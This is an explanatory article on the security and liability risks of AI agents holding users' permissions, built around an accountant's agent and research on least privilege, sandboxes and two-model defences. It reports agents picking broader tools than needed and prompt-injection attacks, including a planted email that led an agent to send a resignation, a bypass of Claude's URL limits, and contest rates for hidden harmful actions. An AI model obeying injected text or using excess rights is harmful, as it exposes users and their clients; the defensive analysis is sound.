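# Security and liability risks of AI agents with broad permissions on users' computers

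## What these agents can do, and how they get permission

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses a series of actions toward a goal a person has given it and carries them out with the tools it is connected to. A chatbot returns text, while an agent can read a message, look up the answer in the user's files and send the reply. The agents now on sale read mail, open files, run programs, sign in to websites and buy things, using the rights of the person or company they work for. Both the security problem and the liability problem stem from those rights. An attacker who gains control of an agent gains the user's rights, and an agent that makes a mistake acts with the same rights. The people who lose money or privacy as a result may be clients or strangers who never chose to use an agent.

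### Model, tools, memory and loop

An agent's decisions come from a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text. The model can only write, so it needs tools to act. A tool is ordinary software that accepts requests in a fixed format, such as a request to search the web, open a file or send a message. When the model writes a request in the right format, the software around the model carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes its next request. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as a repeated sequence of thought, action and observation. Microsoft, which sells companies a system for giving agents their own accounts, describes the loop as running until the agent reaches its goal or a stopping point.

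A user might tell an agent to "pay the electricity bill". The model outputs a request to search the mailbox and gets back three messages. It then requests the attachment on the newest one, reads the amount and account number, opens the bank's website, fills in the payment form and submits it unless something makes it stop for the user's approval. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer set in advance, but the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one, so the same instruction can lead to different actions on different days. The user's instruction and the words on the bill both reach the model as text, through the same channel.

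Memory lets an agent work on something for weeks. Short-term memory is the text the model can take in at one time. Long-term memory is stored in files or databases, from which the agent retrieves whatever seems relevant. Jin and colleagues point out that an error or a planted sentence can stay in memory after the conversation in which it arose and affect what the agent does much later, even for a different user.

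### How a computer and an online service grant rights

A permission is a technical right to read, change or run something. An agent usually needs some permissions from the operating system and others from online services.

Windows, macOS and Linux attach permissions to user accounts. A program runs under the account of the person who starts it, and by default it can open, alter or delete nearly any file that person could. An administrator's account adds the right to install software and change settings for everyone. On phones, each app runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files, programs and networks it can reach, and it needs the user's permission to access the photos, contacts or microphone. Desktop systems now have some of these restrictions too. A Mac prompts the user before an app first opens the Documents folder, but once the user has granted access to the command-line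 window, programs started from that window generally get the same access.

Much of what matters to a working person is now kept by online mail, storage, accounting and banking services rather than on the computer, and each service has its own permissions. An agent can get into these services in two ways. It can use a browser where the user has already logged in. When the user types a password, the service stores a small file in the browser as proof, then treats whatever controls that browser as the user. An agent can also use an access token, a string of characters that a service issues to a program so that the program can connect again without the password. A token can carry fewer rights than the user has, such as the right to read mail but not to send it.

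Agents usually get access to an account through a process like ChatGPT's. The user chooses the account, reviews the permissions that the app requests and approves the connection, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. The underlying process varies between companies. In Microsoft's system, the user signs in, and the agent service exchanges the user's token for a new one that carries both the agent's identity and the rights the user has passed on. The agent can then open only what the user can open and has agreed to share. When no user is present, the agent uses its own token, which carries the agent's own rights.

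A second control sits on top of the token and determines when the agent must show an approval prompt, a request that the user confirm an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings:

- "Always ask" requires confirmation before ChatGPT reads anything from the app or changes anything in it.
- "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but requires confirmation before a change.
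- "Allow low-risk actions" lets it make minor changes too; for riskier ones, such as a purchase, ChatGPT may ask or refuse.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts for every supported action. OpenAI leaves this one out of the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for a single app or account.

Changing the prompt setting does not change the agent's access, though people can easily confuse the two. If a user switches from "Allow all actions" back to "Always ask", the connection keeps all its access until the user disconnects the account. Neither control defines the agent's authority, which is what the user has agreed the agent may do and can be narrower than its permissions.

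### Where the agent runs, and whose login it carries

Most current products use one of four arrangements, which differ a good deal in what a single mistake or break-in can affect.

A local agent runs on the user's own machine with the user's permissions. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can work this way. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people direct through WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack messages, also does. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes how it can access the host computer's file system, command line, browser and other applications. Some people run it on a rented server instead, which keeps it away from the files on their own disk.

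Jin and colleagues divide OpenClaw into five parts. A gateway relays messages from the chat services. A runtime assembles the text that the model reads and keeps the agent's loop running. A layer of tools opens files, drives the browser and sends messages. Add-ons called "skills" extend the agent with third-party code or written instructions. Stored sessions carry information from one conversation to the next. The model comes from an outside supplier, and Wang and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek among the choices. The agent's developer and the model's maker are therefore different parties, which makes it harder to decide who should pay for a loss.

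A browser agent reads web pages and clicks on them. It is either a whole browser, like Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, both released in 2025, or an extension to an ordinary one. It typically has no command line and cannot freely access the disk. But it can act through the accounts the user is signed in to, and a website cannot easily distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. Jin and colleagues count signed-in sessions among the main risks of OpenClaw's browser tool for the same reason.

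A cloud agent runs on a computer that the developer provides and reaches the user's data and services through the accounts the user connects. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are the best-known examples. Meta (2026) gives each person's Muse a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated inside a data centre, which holds the data and credentials for the connected services. Meta says that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, and that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless a second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, approves it. The isolation keeps other people's agents out, but the connected accounts are just as sensitive. SiliconANGLE lists email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps among those that Muse needs for its work. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* that Dots also run on cloud computers and can connect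 with thousands of apps. A cloud agent keeps working after the user closes the laptop, so it may do much of its work with nobody watching.

A company agent serves many people at once. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company's accounting team built one that prepares parts of the monthly closing of the books, including journal entries and balance-sheet reconciliations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* gives two options for whose login a shared agent uses. Each person who runs the agent can sign in with their own account, or the agent can use one shared connection for everybody. For the shared connection, OpenAI recommends a service account, which is created for software to use and belongs to no individual. If the employee who built the agent connects a personal account instead, colleagues may be able to read that employee's data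 and act in that employee's name.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that agents answering in the workplace chat service Slack generally have to use a shared or builder's connection, because Slack cannot pause a run for someone to sign in. OpenAI also lets builders limit what an agent may ask of an app, for example so that it can send mail only to addresses at one company. These limits do not filter the data an app returns, so an agent barred from searching mail for the word "confidential" can still receive a message containing that word through another search.

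### From screenshots to personal agents, 2024–2026

In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer roughly as a person does, by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which controlled a browser running on OpenAI's machines. Coding agents with command-line access spread during the rest of that year, as did the first agent browsers.

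OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and became widely known in early 2026. Wang and colleagues report that it had more than 330,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A star is a kind of bookmark, so the number measures attention and is a poor guide to how many people run the program. OpenAI introduced its shared company agents on 22 April 2026.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, as reported that day in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) for the Associated Press, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). At first Meta offered it only to adults in the United States. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September, describing them in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything", and offered them first on its more expensive subscriptions.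 On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and made them available by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). It had been more cautious with the shared company agents, which were off by default for Enterprise customers at launch. Meta announced Muse's arrival in the EU on 7 December in *Meet Muse* (2026).

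### An accountant's first day with an agent

Consider a self-employed accountant who keeps the books for thirty small businesses. She installs a local agent on her office laptop and gives it three jobs: sort the incoming mail, file the attached documents in the right client's folder, and pay her suppliers' invoices when they fall due. She connects her mailbox and her cloud storage, and she lets the agent use her browser, where she has already signed in to her bank. On the first day the agent can reach:

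- her entire mailbox, including years of letters from clients and the messages that other services send for resetting a password, with the right to send mail in her name;
- every client folder on the laptop and in cloud storage, with tax returns, bank statements, copies of passports, and payslips showing what the clients' own employees earn;
- the accounting software and the tax authority's website, if she has left herself signed in to them on her clients' behalf;
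- her business bank account, at least as far as the bank allows without a further check;
- the command line, and through it any passwords or keys that other programs keep unprotected on the disk.

Using a cloud agent would remove only the command line and the laptop's disk from this list. The mailbox and the cloud storage, which hold most of the client data, would remain. The agent might also be able to write to them as well as read them. OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) describes apps that let ChatGPT fetch information from services such as Gmail, Outlook and Google Drive and write back to them.

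She is the agent's user and, because she uses it in her business, also its deployer. Her clients and their employees, most of whom will not know the agent exists, are third parties, meaning people it affects who did not choose to use it.

An attacker, a software flaw, or the agent's own mistake can harm the accountant and her clients. An attacker might send her an invoice containing text meant to redirect the agent. A flaw in the agent or one of its add-ons might let an outsider get into the laptop without having to mislead the model. Or the agent might pay the same bill twice, or send one client's tax return to another, even with no intruder and no defect in the code around the model. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert who would like such an assistant himself, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he thought the agents could be "taken advantage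 of" or could go beyond their instructions, and that the companies had rushed them out without enough security. The accountant may have trouble telling which cause was responsible, since a payment to the wrong account looks much the same on her bank statement in each case.

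## Why an agent's permissions exceed what the user meant to allow

When the accountant's agent tries to delete a client's folder on her laptop, the operating system checks whether the account the agent runs under has permission to delete it. The account is hers, so the system allows the deletion. The agent's authority depends on whether she wanted the folder deleted, which an ordinary computer does not record.

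A user could try to narrow an agent's permissions to match her wishes, but computers and online services grant rights in much coarser units than the instructions she would give a person. A human bookkeeper told to "pay my suppliers' invoices when they fall due" knows which firms supply the office and would query a bill for work nobody ordered. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, complains that a desktop system has no good way to allow access to everything except the password manager, the bank and a few files containing keys. Separate user accounts would provide that separation, but in practice people do all their work under one.

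### Least privilege

Such broad grants violate the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. It is meant to guard against accidents as much as attacks, because a program with few rights can do little damage when it goes wrong. The paper also lists ease of use as a principle, because people have to apply protection routinely and without effort. With agents, ease of use often conflicts with least privilege.

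Ordinary software was already getting more permissions than it needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts in company clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub in which 99.8% had more rights than they needed. The paper gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with one of the site's older, broad tokens. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can open, but it needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open bug reports in one project.

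A narrower token would be enough for that job, but the next job may be to repair the program, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different project. The maker of a conventional program can list the permissions it needs in advance, whereas the owner of a general-purpose agent must either grant enough for every likely job at once or accept an interruption whenever the work changes. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list can also block access that a task needs while allowing access to unrelated sensitive material.

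Agents also use broader permissions than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30% of the tasks while untried narrow ones were still available. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. When the researchers made the narrow tools fail with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection, many models switched to a broad one. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool straight away in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in 35 more after trying two. The tools were invented and newer models have since come out, so the exact rates matter less than the effect of the failures, especially since dropped connections are common in real work.

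### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its permissions on someone else's behalf even when every access check works as designed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, could write debugging notes to any file the user named. Staff had also given it permission to write in a system directory, where it stored usage statistics and where the company kept its billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the notes. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the company lost its billing information.

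Hardy could find no fault in the code that wrote the notes. The compiler held rights from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. To have the notes written to a file, a user would have to supply a capability for that file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have one.

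An agent that reads the accountant's mail is in a similar position, because it holds her rights and takes in words from people who have none of them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He compares it with databases, which attackers used to trick by typing commands into web forms. Programmers fixed that by passing the user's data to the database separately from the commands, but a language model has no separate channel for commands.

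### The argument and the objections to it

An agent holds the user's rights, and its choices depend on the text it reads. Some of that text comes from strangers, so strangers can influence how the agent uses those rights. The argument for limiting an agent's permissions starts from this influence, though it may be slight. How often an attack succeeds is a separate question that researchers can measure.

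Many installations give an agent all the user's rights, but this is not necessary. An agent can instead use a token with fewer rights or have its own account. The argument then applies to a smaller set of rights, and most remedies work by shrinking that set.

The agent's dependence on text is harder to remove, since an agent can't pay an electricity bill without using the information in it. But the bill only needs to determine the amount and the payee. It should not determine whether the agent also opens the password manager, and some designs enforce that limit.

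An agent restricted to a user's own files can still read text written by strangers. An accountant's files, for example, are mostly documents that other people sent her. In its guidance on OpenClaw, Microsoft (2026) tells organisations to assume that an agent which can browse outside content and install extensions will eventually process something malicious.

People hire human assistants even though they can be fooled too. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker whose employer caps the refunds the worker can give, because some customers will tell misleading stories. A refund cap is a limit on permissions, so the comparison supports the case for limiting an agent's permissions more than it weakens it. The Decoder objects that fraud exploits human inattention and trust, while a language model's weakness is part of its technical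 design. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), concede that people fall for elaborate tricks. One caller who posed as a police officer persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. But people usually know who is asking and what is normal in the job, and they tend to stop when something feels wrong. Schneier and Raghavan found no such reflex in the models of the time. A con artist also usually has to work on one clerk at a time, whereas a single malicious post can reach many agents that read the same feed, as Microsoft notes.

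Better models may well weaken the argument. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but says using one is not always feasible or affordable. In December 2025, it had also written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). Schneier and Raghavan first call the problem unsolvable, then say that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible. The later statement is easier to defend. But even a model that outsiders could not manipulate would make mistakes, and its permissions would determine how much damage they could do.

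David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who writes to the accountant has no right to open her client folders, so the agent shouldn't be able to open them while it reads the stranger's message. Following the rule strictly would also stop the agent from filing the attachment.

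### Separate accounts, separate machines and sandboxes

One of the milder remedies is to give the agent its own account on the computer. Microsoft (2025) did this for Copilot Actions, a trial feature of Windows 11 that stays off until the user enables it. The agent gets a standard account, without administrator rights, and a contained workspace, so Windows can apply different rules to the agent and the user. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes the workspace as a separate Windows session that is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. Somebody still has to decide which folders and programs to share with the agent, and sharing everything would undo most of the benefit.

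Microsoft goes much further for OpenClaw. Its security researchers wrote in February 2026 that the program is "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation". They gave as reasons its limited built-in security controls and the way it combines strangers' code, strangers' text and lasting credentials in one loop. An organisation that still wants to try OpenClaw should:

- run it on a virtual machine or a separate computer that nobody uses for daily work;
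- create accounts and credentials solely for the agent, without administrator's rights;
- give it only data that is not sensitive;
- check its saved instructions for unexpected changes, and be ready to wipe and rebuild the machine.

Microsoft sells many of the monitoring products that the page recommends. But IMDA, the Singapore government's agency for media and digital technology, also describes OpenClaw's built-in controls as limited and recommends least-privilege access. Following this advice makes an agent less useful, because without sensitive data it cannot do most of the office work that people want it for. Microsoft says that, for security reasons, the right decision for most environments may be not to deploy OpenClaw at all.

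A sandbox limits what an agent can reach while it runs on the user's own machine. It works only if all the relevant effects of the agent's actions pass through it, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). For instance, a sandbox around the command line does not stop the agent from sending a message through a connected mailbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents on Macs that protects the computer from the agent by default, but the agent can still read, alter or destroy everything in the folder the user is working in. To prevent data inside the sandbox from leaving over the network, the user has to turn on a switch that blocks all outside traffic except the connection to the model.

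Prasakis also surveyed 68 users of coding agents. Only 26 ran the agent in a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 never had. The 33 who had used a sandbox complained most often about network connections and having to set up their tools and logins again (eight people each), followed by slow or awkward file sharing (seven). The survey was informal and recruited people through Prasakis's contacts and university. Most were engineers and a third worked in security, so sandboxes are probably even rarer among ordinary users. Choosing a sandbox also involves a compromise. Wang and Zheng (2026) say in *Sandlock* that containers and small virtual machines take longer to start and more work to maintain, while simple restrictions on a program give weak guarantees.

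### Rights that expire, and rights for one task

Microsoft recommends short-lived tokens for agents. A token that expires after ten minutes is of little use to a thief who finds it the next day, but it offers no protection while it is valid if someone has misled the agent itself. An agent that works overnight also needs a way to renew its token, or it will stop.

Granting rights per task limits their scope as well as their duration. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) lists several research systems that do this with software outside the model, so a misled model cannot override it. One, AgenTRIM, restricts the tools available at each step. Another, Progent, can narrow an agent's rights automatically but needs approval to widen them.

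Something still has to determine which permissions a task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that ordinary-language instructions can be ambiguous and that a manipulated request may go beyond what the user intended. There is also no agreed way to compare systems that do this. A fair test would measure the attacks stopped as well as the legitimate actions refused, the delays and the burden on users.

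Parkinson and colleagues propose starting an agent with a small set of rights and letting it borrow more, for a limited time, from a budget that refills. Each right has a weight, which might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Borrowing a right uses more of the budget as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as text from strangers, sensitive data, and a way to send things out or change them. The weight is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of that combination present in the session. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two. With all three it is undefined, and the system refuses the request. Giving up a right does not lower φ, because what the agent has already read stays in its context until the session ends.

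The scheme is a proposal and has no results from use yet. It would also block some ordinary work. The accountant's agent, for example, could not sort clients' mail into their folders in a single session, because the task involves strangers' text, confidential data and the power to change files.

### Keeping the planner away from strangers' text

A more thorough remedy uses two models. One plans the work and reads only the user's instruction. The other reads the mail and web pages but has no tools and can only answer questions (*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, 2026). Simon Willison proposed this pattern in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues built on it in 2025 with a system called CaMeL.

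If a user asked CaMeL to pay the electricity bill, its planning model would write a short program to find the newest bill, extract the amount and account number, and pay. Conventional software then runs the program, filling in the values that a second model reads from the bill. A sentence hidden in the bill cannot add a step, because the planning model finishes before anything opens the bill, but it could still supply a false account number. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and fixed rules check the labels before a tool runs, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. For example, a rule could block payment to an account number that came from an email. Labels that track only the values can miss cases where a stranger's text determines which branch of the program runs, so CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to cover those cases.

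*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of protecting agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to write instructions in advance for everything that might appear there. Its plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for simpler tasks with well-defined tools. The paper reports that the protected system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts at each task. Of 109 tasks in the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 62 within five attempts and only 31 on the first.

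The protected agent processed 1.88 times as much text as an unprotected one, which roughly indicates the added computing cost. A variant that consulted the planner again at every step processed 29.6 times as much. Success depended mainly on the quality of the planning model, so the protection would probably reduce success less with the stronger models of late 2026. A deceptive page could still make the reading model report something false, causing the agent to follow a branch of the plan written for other circumstances. Having another model check the answers raised the processing to 6.57 times the unprotected level and did not reliably prevent this.

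### Local and cloud agents compared

Moving to a cloud agent would protect the accountant's laptop but not her linked accounts. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), Codex-style coding agents run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files and limited network access. The move therefore helps a programmer who has access keys stored around the disk far more than someone who keeps nearly everything in online services.

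Microsoft explains that the provider of a hosted agent manages the software and its updates, and security depends mainly on controlling accounts and connections. Anyone who hosts their own agent is also responsible for the machine, the add-ons and the agent's stored memory.

Customers usually cannot inspect the provider's work, and it can be poor. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that IBM researchers ran on two proprietary agent products in 2025. Both products ran in containers with too little isolation. From one, the testers could reach storage that held copies of other code projects connected to the service. In the other, data remained after a session ended, so one user might have been able to see another's data. The researchers reported the flaws to the developers. Both tests predate Muse and Dots.

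### What the accountant could change

If her local agent is OpenClaw, Microsoft's advice rules out using it on her office laptop or with her clients' data, so it could do almost none of the work she wanted done. With another local agent, she could create a separate account on the laptop and share only the client folders with it, which would keep the agent out of the browser where she is signed in to her bank. She could also stop giving the agent the same permissions for three different jobs.

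An agent that sorts a user's email needs permission to read and label messages but not to send them. Without permission to send, it cannot answer clients for the user, but nobody can use it to write to them in the user's name either. It can still read years of confidential email. Password-reset messages should go to a separate mailbox that the agent cannot open.

Filing suits the two-model design because the plan hardly varies. The software has the reading model identify which of the thirty clients each attachment belongs to, then saves the attachment in that client's folder. If the software accepts only one of those thirty names or "none", a hostile document can cause a misfiling but cannot make the agent send anything. She would have to deal with the "none" pile and any misfiled tax returns herself.

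The safest way to handle payments is for the agent to prepare a list and the user to release the money herself at the bank, which takes a few minutes each time. If her bank offers it, she could instead give the agent a second account with a small balance that can pay only suppliers she has already approved, though she would have to add each new supplier by hand. A false invoice in a stranger's name would then fail. But a real supplier's bill for work nobody ordered would still go through if the balance covered it, because the bank can check the payee and the amount but can't tell whether she ordered the work.

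## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Billing for work nobody ordered is an old fraud that works on both people and agents. An attacker can also include text in the bill that is meant for the agent, such as a request for a client's tax return. If the agent treats that text as an instruction, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model by putting malicious instructions into the conversation. In a jailbreak, the user misleads the model, usually to get an answer the developer trained it to refuse. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that people often confuse the two. Developers who do so tend to ignore prompt injection because they think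 a rude or dangerous answer embarrasses only the company that made the model. But the victim of a prompt injection is the user, while someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets what he asked for.

Prompt injection also differs from an ordinary software flaw. A programmer can usually find and correct the faulty code, which stops the attack. In a prompt injection, all the code around the model may work as designed, as it did in Hardy's compiler.

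### Why a model follows a stranger's text

The model receives the text of a bill through the same channel as the user's request. Willison explains that models follow instructions anywhere in their input and cannot reliably rank them by source. OpenAI trains its models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. This training works in most cases but fails in some, and nobody can list the failures in advance.

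Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow a stranger's instructions. If an accountant tells it to "send Mr Jones whatever he's asking for", it should do as Mr Jones asks, up to a point. A human assistant would send last year's accounts but question a request for another client's passport, and the agent has to work out the same limit from context.

Attackers have adapted to better models. OpenAI says that early injections were often blunt commands on a web page, while the most effective recent ones resemble social engineering, which means deceiving people into doing things. One email that outside researchers reported in 2025 read like routine office correspondence and worked in half of the tests. According to OpenAI, filters between the agent and the outside world usually miss such attacks because they would have to detect a lie, often without the facts needed to check it.

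Planted text can make a chatbot give a bad answer, which the user may notice, but an agent acts on the same error. Jin and colleagues identify OpenClaw's tools as the point where an injected instruction becomes a real change to files, accounts or messages. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of the company's own tests. A user asked the browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but a planted email misled the agent into sending the user's resignation to the chief executive.

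### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an attacker could use an agent to steal data. It looks for three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry data out.

The accountant's agent had all three on its first day, and access to her mailbox alone would have been enough. The mailbox holds years of confidential letters, anyone who knows her address can add a message to it, and the agent can send mail in her name. Removing the agent's permission to send mail blocks one way of leaking data, but the local agent can also use her browser and the command line. Willison describes the possible ways to send data out as almost limitless, since nearly any tool that contacts an outside server can carry information to it.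 The mail-sorting job would pass his test only if the agent doing it had no other outside connection that an attacker could use.

The test covers only data theft. An attacker who wants the agent to delete a folder or pay a false bill doesn't need to extract any private data. Parkinson and colleagues account for this in their budget scheme, which gives the power to change things the same weight as the power to send them. Her payments job is risky under that wider test even if the agent can't see any client files.

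Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Nobody can do that for a user who has combined tools from several makers, and new gaps keep appearing in the vendors' own products. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around Anthropic's restrictions on which web addresses Claude could open and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

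Researchers carried out these attacks as demonstrations and reported what they found. In September 2025 Willison told The Economist that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way. The demonstrations show that the attack works on real products, but not how often criminals use it.

### How often attacks succeed

AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two test collections from the time of GPT-4, were researchers' first common measures of prompt injection against agents that use tools. They are now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic says its models have reached the top of most public tests, and that a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security because real attackers will try new ones.

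*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several leading developers. For a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The models acted as agents that used business tools, wrote code or operated a screen. An attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

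Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They worked most often against agents using business tools (4.8%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and agents writing code (2.5%). Despite these low averages, contestants still found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

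Two features of the contest bias these rates in opposite directions. Contestants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. However, the concealment rule excluded successful attacks that the agent's reply revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. If an agent emails clients' tax returns to a stranger, the user is better off learning of it from the agent's reply, but the returns have still been disclosed.

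More capable models were not reliably safer. In the contest, a model's score on a difficult science test was only weakly linked to its resistance to attack, and with 13 models the link could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think that how the maker trains a model matters more.

Later models resist these attacks much better. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, against 1,130 attacks from a further round of the contest, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and the attacks weren't designed for Opus 5. However, *I-HITL* (2026), a paper by outside testers, found a similar ranking. No attack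 in that study worked on a Claude model, but attacks meant to remove a spending cap or steal credentials worked at least once on seven of the ten models tested, and attacks meant to take over an account worked at least once on five.

Anthropic's coding test used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 in its thinking mode, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 13 scenarios. Against the previous model, Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 23 scenarios. Shade had been trained against earlier models in the same scenarios, so an attacker trained directly against Opus 5 might do better.

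The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in one coding test, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface. VentureBeat also found that Opus 4.8 was far more vulnerable in the browser than in the coding environment, after professional attackers had worked on 129 web scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Percentages from different tests are not closely comparable. Opus 4.8 did worse against attacks in coding than the older Opus 4.6, but a harder test may explain that better than a weaker model.

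### What a small percentage adds up to

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred.

Real attempts are not fully independent. Some tasks are easy to subvert and others resist nearly every attack, so once attackers have subverted the easy ones, further attempts add fewer new successes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one, ten and a hundred attempts, and the table compares these and other measurements with the formula.

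| Model and test | One attempt | Measured after more attempts | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, contest attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% | Anthropic |
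| Claude Opus 5, contest attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 33% of scenarios after 200 | 67% | Anthropic |

The formula overstates the risk in every case, and the error grows with the number of attempts. But the measured risk still rises to many times that of a single attempt.

The formula is much closer to accurate for a weak model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family and found that repeated attempts were close to independent. An attacker who varied the message would succeed 86% of the time within three attempts and 99.6% within ten. Adding a warning to the model's instructions lowered the ten-attempt figure to 99.4%. OpenClaw lets users choose the model, and those who pick one this small to save money get very little of the resistance that Anthropic measured.

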